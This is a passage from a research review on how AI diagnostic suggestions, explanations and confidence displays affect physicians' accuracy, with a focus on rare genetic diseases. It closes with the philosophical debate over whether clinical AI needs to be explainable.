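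Whether such a rise helps patients depends on how often the tool is right when it and the physician disagree. As an invented example, suppose a geneticist and a tool disagree about 100 patients in each of two clinics. In clinic A, the tool is right for 50 patients, the geneticist is right for 30, and both are wrong for 20. Clinic B sees diseases that the tool diagnoses less accurately, so the tool is right for 30 patients and the geneticist for 50.

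| How often the geneticist switches to the tool's answer | Correct in clinic A | Correct in clinic B |
|---|---|---|
| Half the time | 40 | 40 |
| 80% of the time, whether the tool is right or wrong | 46 | 34 |
| 80% when the tool is right, 20% when it is wrong | 64 | 64 |

An explanation that only makes the tool more convincing would move the geneticist from the first row to the second. She would get six more patients right in clinic A and six fewer in clinic B, though her trust would rise equally in both. In clinic A, always replacing her answer with the tool's would do better still, at 50, so the explanation there is only an indirect way of getting her to follow the tool.

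An explanation that helps her tell right answers from wrong ones would move her to the third row, where the results are much better in both clinics. But she would still switch in 50 of the 100 cases in clinic A, as often as before, and in only 38 in clinic B. Her answers to a questionnaire about trust in the tool might show no change or even a fall. In a study that measured only average trust, the most useful explanation could therefore appear to fail and a merely persuasive one appear to succeed.

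To show that explanations help, researchers have to report trust or reliance separately for cases where the AI is right and cases where it is wrong. Sümer and colleagues reported confidence this way and found small changes in the right direction. Ud Din and colleagues found only six studies that explicitly tested whether explanations stopped clinicians from accepting wrong predictions, and just two of these had positive results.

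Physicians' opinions of whether an explanation helped them are not a reliable measure of its effect. Spitzer and colleagues found that radiologists rated the three formats as similarly helpful, even though their accuracy differed by almost 10 percentage points between the best and the worst. Ud Din and colleagues describe a study in which 27 ophthalmologists often overestimated how well they understood AI outputs. The physicians who used RaDaR rated it as more helpful than the other group rated internet search, and they did answer more accurately. But they also became more confident in their mistakes, which their ratings did not show.

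### Which findings apply to rare diseases

The benefit of a good suggestion is probably the finding that applies best to rare diseases, because Chen and colleagues tested it on them directly. Without help, their physicians diagnosed only about one case in eight correctly, so there were few correct diagnoses for wrong advice to change. The same is probably true of a family doctor who has never seen Kabuki syndrome. For her, the main danger of a wrong suggestion may be that it gives her a reason to stop looking, and the confidence figures show that this danger is real.

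The size of the benefit applies less well to family practice. Every patient in the trial had a rare disease, so the trial couldn't measure false alarms among patients who don't have one.

Saliency maps performed poorly in studies of brain scans, bone images and faces, and the study of faces used five genetic syndromes. These results probably apply to rare diseases too, since there is no obvious reason to expect saliency maps to do better there.

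The primary care physicians' resistance to wrong advice seems the finding least likely to carry over to rare diseases. If Xu is right, that resistance depends on knowing enough to check the explanation. A physician who reads a fluent paragraph about a disease she has never heard of may respond more like the lay people in the skin study than like the physicians. An experienced geneticist knows more rare diseases, but there are so many that she will often be in the same position.

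The effect of detailed written reasoning is less clear. Spitzer and colleagues left out the most difficult cases, including very rare diagnoses known only from case reports. Reasoning might help physicians more with such diseases, or mislead them more, because it tells them things they don't know. The physicians in the skin study gained least from written explanations, but they had only a single photograph to check them against.

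In a clinic, physicians can also examine the patient again after reading a model's explanation, which the trials mostly didn't allow. If a model lists raised fingertip pads as a common sign of Kabuki syndrome, the geneticist can check the girl's fingers. The explanation would then be useful even if it didn't reflect the model's reasoning or improve the geneticist's initial diagnosis. The randomised trials of RaDaR and GPT-4 scored diagnoses from a fixed set of information, so they couldn't detect this benefit. A trial could detect it by recording which examinations and tests physicians chose next.

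A trial that isolated the effect of explanations on rare disease diagnosis would have to be much larger than RaDaR's. Chen and colleagues calculated that they needed 35 physicians per group to detect a difference of 16 percentage points, but explanations seem to make a smaller difference, if any. By the same calculation, detecting a difference of 5 points would take about 360 physicians per group. Giving each physician 20 cases instead of five would reduce this to roughly 90, if most of the variation in scores is due to chance.

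## How physicians respond to wrong AI advice, and what reduces the harm

When an AI tool is wrong, physicians who see its suggestion usually do worse than they would have without it. In the facial analysis trial, for example, geneticists gave about 21 fewer correct answers per 100 faces when they saw wrong predictions. An explanation could prevent this by exposing the mistake, but it often just makes the wrong suggestion more convincing.

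### Why a wrong answer can come with good reasons

Suppose a language model wrongly suggests Noonan syndrome for the two-year-old girl, citing her short stature, low muscle tone and late speech. All three findings are in her notes and occur in Noonan syndrome. A geneticist who has seen many children with Noonan and Kabuki syndromes can check the suggestion against what she sees in the girl. A family doctor who has never seen either syndrome can't judge the diagnosis directly, so she judges the reasons, which would be just as accurate and relevant if the girl did have Noonan syndrome.

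A fluent explanation is evidence for a diagnosis only if models write fluent explanations more often when they are right. If they write them equally often when they are wrong, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the explanation should not change the physician's estimate. *When Medical AI Explanations Help and When They Harm* (Khanna, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes mathematically what happens when a physician gives an explanation too much weight. Say she thinks one of five options has a 30% chance of being correct, and an AI that is right 73% of the time recommends it. If the AI's errors fall evenly on the other four options, her probability should rise to 82%. If a persuasive explanation makes the recommendation seem like evidence twice as strong, her probability rises to 90%, whether or not the AI is right.

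Their model assumes that explanations for right and wrong answers are equally good on average, which is probably a bit too strong. In the Boston study of unsolved cases, o3 Deep Research gave much lower confidence ratings when its answers were wrong or unknown, but a reader can easily miss such differences. In *Fool Me Once?* (2024), 85 doctors and medical students each read 80 chest X-rays with different kinds of explanation or none. Written explanations led participants to rely too much on the AI, and when its advice was wrong, explanations with correct content misled them into agreeing with that advice.

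Explanations help when they make an answer easy to check. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites five studies with 731 participants in which explanations reduced overreliance only if checking the answer took less effort than solving the problem. A physician can check "She has raised fingertip pads" with less effort than making the diagnosis, but properly checking "Her features are typical of Noonan syndrome" means working out the diagnosis again.

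Physicians find AI advice harder to check when the disease is unfamiliar. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that people defer to an algorithm more as its output becomes harder to verify, and that non-specialists and junior trainees agree with wrong outputs more often. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build the system's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

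| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the very experienced radiologists lost almost half their accuracy when the AI's advice was wrong, on a type of image they read routinely. A senior geneticist considering a disease she has never seen may respond more like the inexperienced radiologists.

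### An experiment with 257 medical students

Khanna and colleagues gave 257 Chinese medical students 15 questions each (3,855 decisions in total). Each question asked which of five drugs to prescribe. Students divided 100 percentage points among the drugs, saw advice from GPT-4o, and then divided the points again. The main measure was the average share they gave to the correct drug, which the researchers call "diagnostic accuracy" even though it measures prescribing. The AI was right 73.4% of the time, and about half the students also saw its reasons.

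The study has two versions, which report different results. The undated draft, *AI Transparency Paradox* by Khanna, Wang and colleagues, appears to be the earlier one.

| Effect of explanations, in percentage points | AI right | AI wrong | Net effect as stated | Net effect recalculated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undated draft | +4.3 | −4.6 | +3.2 | +1.9 |
| 2025 version | +6.3 | −4.9 | +3.3 | +3.3 |

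The net effect in the draft should be 1.9, which is 4.3 times 73.4% minus 4.6 times 26.6%. The draft's figure of 3.2 is the first product alone, so the researchers seem to have forgotten to subtract the harm. The 2025 figures are consistent with each other and probably the better ones to use. Either way, the explanations helped on average because the AI was right nearly three times as often as it was wrong.

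That average hides a large difference between students who had initially favoured the correct drug and those who hadn't.

| Student's first choice | AI's advice | Final accuracy without explanation | Final accuracy with explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 96.2% | 96.8% |
| Right | Wrong | 35.7% | 21.3% |
| Wrong | Right | 74.6% | 88.4% |
| Wrong | Wrong | 4.9% | 3.6% |

Explanations could do little to help students who started out right, but could hurt them a lot. The AI would have to be right about 96% of the time for explanations to help these students as much as they hurt, compared with 9% for students who started out wrong. The table also shows that wrong advice did a lot of harm even without an explanation, since students who had favoured the correct drug ended up giving it only 35.7% of their points.

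If this carries over to rare diseases, explanations would help a family doctor who would almost never make the diagnosis alone, but harm a geneticist who had already recognised it. They would also make the family doctor more certain when the AI was wrong. In those cases, explanations raised the students' certainty from 0.84 to 0.89, on a scale where 1 means putting every point on one drug. RaDaR likewise made physicians more confident in their wrong diagnoses.

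### Explanations written to mislead

Teng, Tan and colleagues (2026) tested deliberately wrong explanations in *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration*. They randomly assigned 111 medical students, who had not yet started their main clinical rotations, to three groups of 37. Each student answered 25 multiple-choice questions with no explanation, a correct one or a misleading one. The misleading explanations often drew a false conclusion from true statements. The figures below are from Solan (2026), *AI misinformation 'significantly' lowers diagnostic accuracy in novice medical students*.

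| | No explanation | Correct | Misleading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 21% | 23% | 9% |
| Confidence, out of 3 | 1.42 | 1.90 | 1.92 |
| Share of errors that were the option the misleading explanation promoted | 25% | 30% | 70% |

Students given misleading explanations chose the wrong option being promoted about 64% of the time, compared with about 20% for students given no explanations. They answered 91% of the questions wrong, and 70% of those wrong answers were the promoted option. On the most persuasive questions, 82% chose it. The students given misleading explanations were as confident as those given correct ones, and no more confident when they were right than when they were wrong.

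Teng and colleagues conclude that misinformation does more harm than correct guidance does good. A misleading explanation moved students 44 points toward one option, while a correct one moved them 2 points toward the right answer. The harm is clear, but the lack of benefit is odd. The correct explanations may have pointed less plainly to an option, which would make the comparison unfair. Students without help scored 21%, about what they would get by guessing among five options. They are therefore a poor model for an experienced physician, though perhaps not for a physician facing a disease she has never heard of.

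An editorial on this trial, *Reconciling how clinical reasoning is learned in the age of artificial intelligence* (Ong, Sui and colleagues, 2026), contrasts it with a year-long study of 372 senior students who used AI under the supervision of experienced clinicians. In that study, greater use of AI was associated with better critical thinking later on, but the students rated their own critical thinking, so this is weak evidence that supervision protects against wrong advice.

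### Heat maps and training did not solve the problem

Concern that explanations may not protect clinicians from wrong AI advice goes back at least to a 2023 *JAMA* vignette study by Jabbour and colleagues. In the study, 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants judged whether patients with respiratory failure had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD). All of them saw an AI model's ratings for some patients, and half also saw heat maps of the areas of the chest X-ray that the model had used (University of Michigan, *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*). Ratings from a deliberately biased model lowered the clinicians' accuracy, and the heat maps did not eliminate the effect (*AI Consilium*, 2026).

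A 2025 trial in Pakistan suggests that teaching physicians about AI isn't enough to prevent harm from wrong advice. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports on 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose whether to consult advice from GPT-4o. Half the physicians got the model's advice unaltered. For the other half, the researchers had inserted errors into the advice on three of the six cases.

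| | Unaltered advice | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 points (−19.7 to −8.3) |
| Correct leading diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 points (−26.6 to −10.0) |

A single piece of wrong advice probably had about twice as large an effect as these differences, because half of the second group's cases contained no error. If both groups did equally well on those cases, the errors lowered the second group's reasoning scores by about 28 points on each of the other three. The drop was this large even though only about 70% of participants chose to consult ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

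The trial had no group without AI, so some of the loss could come from the absence of good advice rather than from harm caused by bad advice. It also had no untrained group, so the course may have helped somewhat, but it didn't fully protect the physicians from bad advice.

### Committing to a diagnosis first

Researchers have also tried making people commit to an answer before they see the AI's. This is a form of cognitive forcing, which *AI Watchdog* reports reduces overreliance in simple one-off decisions more dependably than explanations do. But in a study of 373 people judging psychiatric patients' risk of violence, three cognitive forcing methods failed to reduce bias from the AI's recommendations, particularly among participants who don't much enjoy effortful thinking.

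In two experiments described earlier, the 257 students and the 31 geneticists in the facial analysis trial all recorded their own answer before they saw the AI's advice. Both groups still lost a lot of accuracy when the advice was wrong. But with a written diagnosis, a geneticist can see afterwards that she changed her mind and ask what new evidence made her do it.

A physician should probably keep her own diagnosis from the model until it has answered. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, compared a sample of cases in which physicians gave GPT-4 their own answers at the start with cases in which the model answered first. All three of the physician's initial diagnoses appeared in the model's list in 48% of cases when it had seen them and in 3% when it hadn't, even though the researchers had told it to disregard the physician's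 answers. Newer models may have the same weakness, as indicated by the title of *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026), a study that included GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

Simply asking physicians to think about how much to trust the AI seems to do little. In *Facilitating Trust Calibration in Artificial Intelligence–Driven Diagnostic Decision Support Systems*, physicians who did this were no more accurate than those who didn't, and they overestimated the AI's accuracy by about 30%. They received no warning when they were trusting it too much.

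### Warnings about particular answers

*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026), a later trial by Qazi, Ali and colleagues, tested that kind of warning. In the trial, 72 physicians with AI training diagnosed six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1. As in the earlier trial, three of the six recommendations contained deliberate errors. Half the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, along with a score and a traffic light for each recommendation. The score was the average of ratings by three language models from different families.

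The physicians who got the warnings scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). That is about half of the 14-point drop that wrong advice caused in the 2025 trial, although the two trials used different models. The interval is wide, so the true benefit could be very small or nearly as large as that drop.

Qazi and colleagues call the warnings a nudge, but the traffic light also gave physicians new information, because a red light meant other models had found something wrong with the answer. Other models may fairly easily spot errors that researchers insert into a good answer. But if ChatGPT itself mistakes Kabuki syndrome for Noonan syndrome because the girl's notes are vague, three other models reading the same notes may well make the same mistake, and the light would then be green. The trial would have been more relevant to practice if it had used the model's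 own errors.

### Stating how uncertain the model is

A model can also give a probability for each answer. In the experiment by Khanna and colleagues, half of the students saw one recommended drug, and the other half saw the AI's top two with probabilities, such as 70% and 30%.

| What students saw | Accuracy when AI was right | Accuracy when AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| One drug | 89.0% | 10.4% |
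| One drug with explanation | 95.6% | 7.3% |
| Two drugs with probabilities | 85.7% | 18.2% |
| Two drugs with probabilities and explanation | 91.7% | 11.6% |

Adding an explanation to wrong advice lowered students' accuracy by 6.6 points with probabilities and 3.1 points without. Khanna and colleagues conclude that probabilities make explanations more harmful, but the difference between the two losses is well within the uncertainty, and the students who saw probabilities had more accuracy to lose. They did better under wrong advice than the students who saw one drug, with or without an explanation. This may be partly because the AI's second choice was sometimes right.

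Showing probabilities also made students follow correct advice less fully. Among students who saw explanations, adding probabilities lowered scores by 3.9 points when the AI was right and raised them by 4.3 points when it was wrong, so probabilities would improve scores overall only if the AI was right less than about 52% of the time. The AI in this experiment was right more often than that, but rare disease tools often fall below that level. DeepRare, for instance, ranked the correct disease first in 29% of the cases from a Boston hospital.

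All this depends on the model's probabilities being reasonably well calibrated. In a test on X-rays, many open and specialised medical models were often wrong with medium to high confidence, according to The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong*. A physician would be better off not seeing a "90%" from such a model.

The wider literature is just as divided. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* (Strong, Rogers and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 140 studies, 53 of which dealt with explanations or displays of uncertainty. Of these 53, 38 found benefits and 22 found problems such as overreliance or extra mental effort, so at least seven found both.

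### Models that withhold an answer

If a system could detect when a model's prediction was likely to be wrong, it could withhold that prediction. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 259 clinicians, who decided how to treat patients with respiratory failure. Each clinician treated three patients without AI and six with it. One group saw all the model's predictions for pneumonia, heart failure and COPD. For the other group, the system replaced wrong predictions with a message that the model was deferring to the clinician.

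For conditions the model got wrong, clinicians chose the right treatment 62% of the time without AI and 50% of the time when they saw the wrong prediction. Withholding the prediction restored part of the lost accuracy, but clinicians then left more conditions that needed treatment untreated than they did without AI.

They seem to have taken the model's deferral as a sign that the patient did not have the condition, even though they had all ticked a box beforehand confirming that a model that defers "may or may not believe the patient has the condition". Similarly, in a genetics clinic, if a tool defers instead of suggesting a syndrome for the girl, her doctor may wrongly take that as a reason to cancel the exome.

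A tool in clinical use would probably do worse than this one. Jabbour and colleagues decided which predictions to withhold by using the patients' known diagnoses, which a tool wouldn't have for a new patient. As a result, their system withheld every wrong prediction and few correct ones.

### Alternatives and evidence against the suggestion

Another approach is to give physicians something to weigh against the AI's suggestion. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues, 2026) tested one form of this with 228 US critical care physicians, who chose fluids and blood pressure drugs for patients with sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. The cases were difficult, and the AI did badly on them. Some physicians saw its single recommendation, some saw two or three options to consider, and others saw options to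 avoid. Five experts had rated every possible choice beforehand.

| What physicians saw | Optimal choices | Optimal choices if they had always followed the AI |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 47.1% | |
| One recommendation | 56.3% | 31.8% |
| Options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| Options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |

The single recommendation did best, although the researchers had expected the less directive formats to protect physicians from poor advice. It was significantly better than showing options to avoid, but not significantly better than no AI. Physicians with a single recommendation still followed poor advice too often. They chose the AI's exact plan in 26.8% of decisions, compared with 8.0% without AI, and the increase was about as large for poor advice as for good. But when the advice was poor, many chose a plan one step away from it, such as giving a little more fluid, and these plans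 were often optimal.

A study of sepsis probably offers its most useful lesson for rare diseases in showing that physicians can adapt what they do with an AI's advice. This is possible even when the diagnosis itself can't be adjusted by one step, as with Noonan and Kabuki syndromes. If the AI suggests Noonan syndrome and recommends testing the Noonan genes, a physician can order an exome, which covers those genes and the Kabuki gene *KMT2D*. The physicians in the sepsis study took a median of 106 seconds per case, so adapting the advice did not require long deliberation.

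There is less evidence on whether it helps to show physicians the findings that count against a diagnosis. LIRICAL shows these findings as bars that point left, and a geneticist can ask a language model which typical features of Noonan syndrome the girl lacks. This should help, because a reader who sees only supporting reasons may not notice what is missing. But a model asked for objections will usually find some, even to a correct diagnosis. A trial would therefore have to count both the correct and the wrong suggestions that physicians dropped because of the objections.

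### Separate analyses followed by a comparison

Everett and colleagues tested a combination of these methods. Their customised version of GPT-4 analysed each case, then produced a table showing where it and the physician agreed and disagreed, with evidence for and against each diagnosis. The trial included 70 American physicians, nearly all in internal medicine. One group saw the model's analysis before giving their own, and the other gave theirs first.

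| | Average score | Seconds per case |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians without AI | 75% | |
| Model's analysis first | 85% | 631 |
| Physician's analysis first | 82% | 688 |
| Model alone | 87% | |

Both groups did significantly better than physicians without AI. The order made no significant difference to the overall score, but physicians who saw the model's analysis first scored 8.9 points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps. Physicians who committed to their own answer first took 57 seconds longer per case, which could be due to chance. When the researchers left out six physicians who hadn't followed the instructions, the difference grew to 92 seconds and became significant.

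Committing to an answer before seeing the model's analysis may still help. The model alone scored about as well as either group, so physicians who followed it closely would usually have gained. An independent opinion should help when the model is wrong, but this trial contained too little wrong advice to measure that benefit. Among physicians who answered first, scores on the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12 after they saw the model's analysis, so seeing it can also lead a physician to abandon a good answer.

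Everett and colleagues credit the collaborative design for the gains, because an earlier trial that used the same cases had found no significant benefit from ordinary GPT-4. But 32% of the physicians in the earlier trial had never used such a model, compared with 8% in this one. The score without AI also came from physicians' initial answers, before they looked at the case again, so some of their improvement may have come from thinking about it twice. A group using ordinary GPT-4 in the same trial would have helped to show whether the collaborative design caused the gains.

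An extra minute or two is a trivial delay for an undiagnosed child. Using the method for every patient in a busy general clinic would be harder to justify. Written cases also leave out the time a physician spends examining the patient and tracking down records. *AI Consilium* also mentions a 2025 trial in which physicians using GPT-4 made better management decisions but took longer to make them.

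### Rejecting correct advice

Physicians can also lose accuracy by ignoring a tool that is right. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial of 50 physicians in which GPT-4 alone scored 16 percentage points higher than physicians using conventional resources. Giving physicians access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve their scores. Some of them presumably saw the right diagnosis and dismissed it. Others may never have got it from the model, since many had little practice in writing prompts.

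Explanations can reduce this error, as they did for the students who had started with the wrong drug and then got correct advice. Making physicians more sceptical of AI in general could undo this benefit. It would reduce the harm from wrong advice, but physicians would also miss more correct suggestions. A trial that used mostly wrong advice would make this approach look better than it is.

In rare diseases, rejecting a correct suggestion can delay a diagnosis by years, because nobody else may think of the disease. Following a wrong one often leads only to an unnecessary test, provided the physician treats the suggestion as a reason to test and not as a diagnosis. Suppose a tool suggests a disease for each of 100 undiagnosed children and is right about 30 of them. A physician who orders a suitable genetic test for all 100 gets up to 30 diagnoses and at least 70 results that don't support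 the suggestion. A physician who dismisses half of the wrong suggestions and a fifth of the correct ones orders 41 fewer tests, but six children for whom the tool was right stay undiagnosed.

A wrong suggestion does more harm when acting on it is dangerous, as with a toxic drug or an operation, or when the physician stops looking for a diagnosis after a negative test. For the girl with Kabuki syndrome, a test of the Noonan genes would do little harm unless her doctor took the normal result to mean that she had no genetic disease.

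## Whether a physician must understand the model to rely on it

A geneticist who sees Kabuki syndrome at the top of a model's list of possible diagnoses usually can't follow the calculation that put it there. Researchers disagree about whether this matters. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* (Blackman and Veerapen, 2025) reviewed 34 publications on whether medical AI has to be explainable and found no consensus, and no trend over the six years the publications covered.

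People disagree partly about what a physician needs to understand. Those who defend opaque models think a physician can rely on one without knowing how it works or why it picked a particular disease for a particular child, but they still want good evidence of how well it performed on similar patients.

### Treatments that work for unknown reasons

Blackman and Veerapen describe the philosopher London as the leading advocate of putting accuracy first. London argues that few of the causes medicine deals with are understood, and that findings from rigorous tests are often more reliable than the theories meant to explain them. Another paper in the review gives the examples of paracetamol, the diabetes drug metformin and gastric bypass surgery, which all help patients although nobody fully understands how.

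Plausible theories have also done harm. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy for breast cancer because they believed that removing more tissue made the cancer less likely to return, until clinical trials showed that they were wrong.

On this view, choosing a less accurate tool because it is easier to understand can harm patients. Suppose an opaque tool finds the right disease for 60 of 100 children and a transparent one finds it for 50. A physician who picks the transparent tool correctly diagnoses ten fewer children, unless understanding it lets her catch enough of its mistakes to make up the difference. Little is known about whether it would, because trials have usually tested explanations added to opaque models rather than models that were transparent to begin with. Those added explanations seldom helped physicians catch mistakes.

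The comparison with drugs has weaknesses. Critics quoted by Blackman and Veerapen point out that researchers can often apply a drug trial's results to other patients, whereas a model may fail at another hospital in the same city. One model for detecting diabetic eye disease did better than expert ophthalmologists during training, but couldn't grade many images from a hospital in Thailand because the lighting was poor. A tool that analyses photographs of faces could easily have the same problem.

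Another critic notes that a doctor who prescribes lithium knows what she weighed in her decision. She can decide against the drug if the trials included hardly anyone of her patient's age or ethnicity. Blackman and Veerapen reply that she can make the same check for an opaque model by comparing her patient with the people in its training data. This is a good reply, but it works only if the developer publishes a description of those people. For the two-year-old girl, the geneticist would want to know how many patients with Kabuki syndrome the tool was trained on, as well as their ages and ancestry.

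Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025), in *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*, think medical AI is better compared to an X-ray machine than to a drug. Only specialists may operate an X-ray machine, because the operator must know enough about how it works to control the ways it can fail.

### Durán and Jongsma on reliable processes

Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, give the argument from accuracy a philosophical basis, which they call computational reliabilism. On this view, a physician is justified in believing a result if the process that produced it gives trustworthy results most of the time. If a system for calculating chemotherapy doses has proved reliable, for example, she can believe its result without being able to follow the calculation.

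Four kinds of evidence can help show that a system is reliable. Developers can compare its results with known solutions and real data, and can check that the results don't depend on a quirk of the model. The system's past successes and failures also count, as does the judgement of experts.

Durán and Jongsma also think that explanations can't solve the problem of opacity. If a second program explains the first, the physician needs a reason to trust the second, which is often just as hard to inspect. This is a strong objection to saliency maps, since different methods can give conflicting maps. It applies much less to LIRICAL, which shows its own calculation. Durán and Jongsma are not entirely consistent, because they say that their approach doesn't require transparency but later call transparency necessary, though not sufficient, for establishing that an algorithm is reliable.

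Even a justified belief in a model's prediction doesn't settle what the physician should do. Durán and Jongsma give the example of an algorithm that detects a raised risk of sepsis in a premature baby. Some physicians would give antibiotics immediately, while others would wait for symptoms because antibiotics have side effects. Both groups can accept the prediction, and both are trying to keep the baby safe.

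In *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms* (2021), Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues found some of these arguments compelling but still saw reasons for fear. In *Response to our reviewers*, Durán and Jongsma acknowledged that one of their critics' main concerns was whether reliabilism can replace transparency.

### Measuring reliability with five patients

Reliabilism depends on a track record, but for many rare diseases there is hardly any. If researchers can find only five patients with a disease and a tool correctly diagnoses four of them, its measured accuracy is 80%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 28% to 99.5%. A tool with a true accuracy of 28% would get at least four out of five right in about one in 40 such tests, and a tool with a true accuracy of 99.5% would miss at least one patient about as often.

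| Correct diagnoses | Measured accuracy | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| 4 of 5 | 80% | 28% to 99% |
| 16 of 20 | 80% | 56% to 94% |
| 40 of 50 | 80% | 66% to 90% |
| 400 of 500 | 80% | 76% to 83% |

A clinical geneticist told Hallowell, Badger and colleagues (2023, *Democratising or disrupting diagnosis?*) that even 20 patients can be hard to find. Developers also need some of these patients' photographs to train the tool, and can't fairly test it on the same ones. If the 20 patients came equally from four ancestries, each group would have only five, and the tool's accuracy for each would be as uncertain as in the first row of the table.

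Durán and Jongsma distinguish a reliable process from one that gets its results right by luck. The two are hard to tell apart in a test on five patients, because a tool that is right half the time would get at least four out of five right in about 19% of such tests.

A good overall record can hide complete failure on one disease. This is a problem for a reliabilist who replies that the tool's record includes every disease it diagnoses, not just the one in question. Suppose a tool is right in 800 of 990 cases of better-known diseases and in none of ten cases of a very rare one. Its overall accuracy is 80%, and leaving out the ten very rare cases would raise it by less than one percentage point. *An evidence informed framework for artificial intelligence in rare breast cancers* (2026) warns that overall accuracy can hide failures on rare cancer subtypes, and recommends reporting results for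 each subtype with the number of cases and the uncertainty.

If a tool is well calibrated across hundreds of diseases, its stated probability is a reasonable first estimate even for a disease it has rarely handled. The physician should be less confident in that estimate, especially if the disease closely resembles a more common one that the tool has handled more often.

The other kinds of evidence, which are stability, track record and expert judgement, help only a little. A geneticist can test a tool's stability on a single patient by taking another photograph or rewording the notes, but a stable tool can still give the same wrong answer every time. A track record builds up slowly if a clinic sees one patient with the disease every ten years. Expert judgement is also limited, because few experts have seen many patients with the disease.

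### Rudin's case for interpretable models

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that developers should make models for such decisions interpretable from the start, rather than build an opaque model and then a second model to explain it, as is usual. "Explanations must be wrong," she writes, because a completely faithful explanation would be the same as the original model, and nobody would then need the original. If an explanation matches the model 90% of the time, the user can't know whether a given case is among the other 10%.

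An explanation can match a model's predictions but give the wrong reasons for them. Rudin describes models that use age and criminal record to predict whether someone will be arrested again. Age and criminal record are both correlated with race in the data she has studied, so a second model built to explain one of these models could closely match its predictions by using race. The explanation would give race as the reason, although the original model never used it.

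An explanation can be incomplete without being false, as with the similar patients that GestaltMatcher finds, so Rudin's claim that explanations "must be wrong" is too strong. But Rudin is right that a physician can't judge from an incomplete explanation whether the missing part matters.

Rudin also calls it a myth that interpretable models are necessarily less accurate. When she worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms differed by at most 1% in performance on the same data, but being able to interpret the results let the team correct errors in the data and make much better predictions. She also describes a model with three simple rules that predicts new arrests about as accurately as COMPAS, a commercial program with more than 130 inputs.

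Rudin's argument is strongest when the data consist of features that already have a meaning, such as HPO terms. This fits the comparison in which LIRICAL did about as well as Exomiser, even though LIRICAL shows its calculations. The argument is weaker for photographs and clinical notes, though Rudin thinks image models can also be made partly interpretable without losing accuracy. In the recent comparisons, language models did better than the older tools, including LIRICAL, and nobody has yet built an interpretable model that matches them on full clinical notes.

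Rudin suggests that, for certain high-stakes decisions, nobody should deploy an opaque model if an interpretable one performs equally well. For rare diseases, this rule would probably still allow the best current language models. She also makes a weaker proposal, that organisations introducing opaque models should have to report how accurate interpretable ones are, which would be useful to a hospital. If a language model found the right disease in 60% of the hospital's cases and LIRICAL in 58%, the hospital might well prefer LIRICAL, but probably not if LIRICAL's figure were 40%.

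The shortage of patients also strengthens Rudin's case for interpretable models. With five patients, testing can't show whether an opaque model has learned the features of the disease or something irrelevant, such as the lighting at the hospital that treated most of them. A geneticist can at least compare an interpretable model's list of features with published descriptions of the disease. The breast cancer framework suggests that interpretable models with features chosen in advance may be preferable when there are too few patients for a complex model.

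### Explaining a single prediction

Most facial analysis tools and language models don't meet Rudin's standard, so developers add explanations afterwards. In 2021, Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam criticised the use of such explanations for individual patients. Cinà and colleagues summarise their view as follows: explanations can help people study a model's general behaviour, but users often can't tell whether an explanation for one patient makes sense and have to rely on intuition. For example, a geneticist may be reassured by a heat map that marks the eyebrows in red because she would have looked there too, even if the network was responding to a shadow.

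Cinà and colleagues reply that this problem mainly affects images, because a single pixel has no medical meaning. When a model uses health records, an explanation can include a glucose level, and a physician can judge whether it is relevant. The same is true of HPO terms.

They also argue that explanations can help developers discard clinically implausible models before starting an expensive trial. This would be especially valuable for rare diseases, where there may never be enough patients for a large trial. But the shortage of patients can also make explanations less reliable. The breast cancer framework warns that saliency maps and lists of important features may be unstable when a model has learned from too few cases.

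Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring (2026), in *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations in Medical AI*, argue that an explanation can be useful even if it doesn't reproduce the model's reasoning. Scientists learn from simplified models that are literally false, and physicians' explanations often don't match how they reached a judgement. Hatherley and colleagues cite a study by Senoner and colleagues in which saliency maps made radiologists 4.7 percentage points more accurate at finding lung lesions. They say the maps helped experts follow correct predictions and overrule wrong ones.

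Haas, Högemann and Thomas (2026), in *Prescribing a dose of transparency*, describe what appears to be the same study. They also report higher accuracy, but say that radiologists with heat maps overruled wrong predictions *less* often. If so, the gain came from following correct advice more often, and would shrink or disappear with a tool that was wrong more often.

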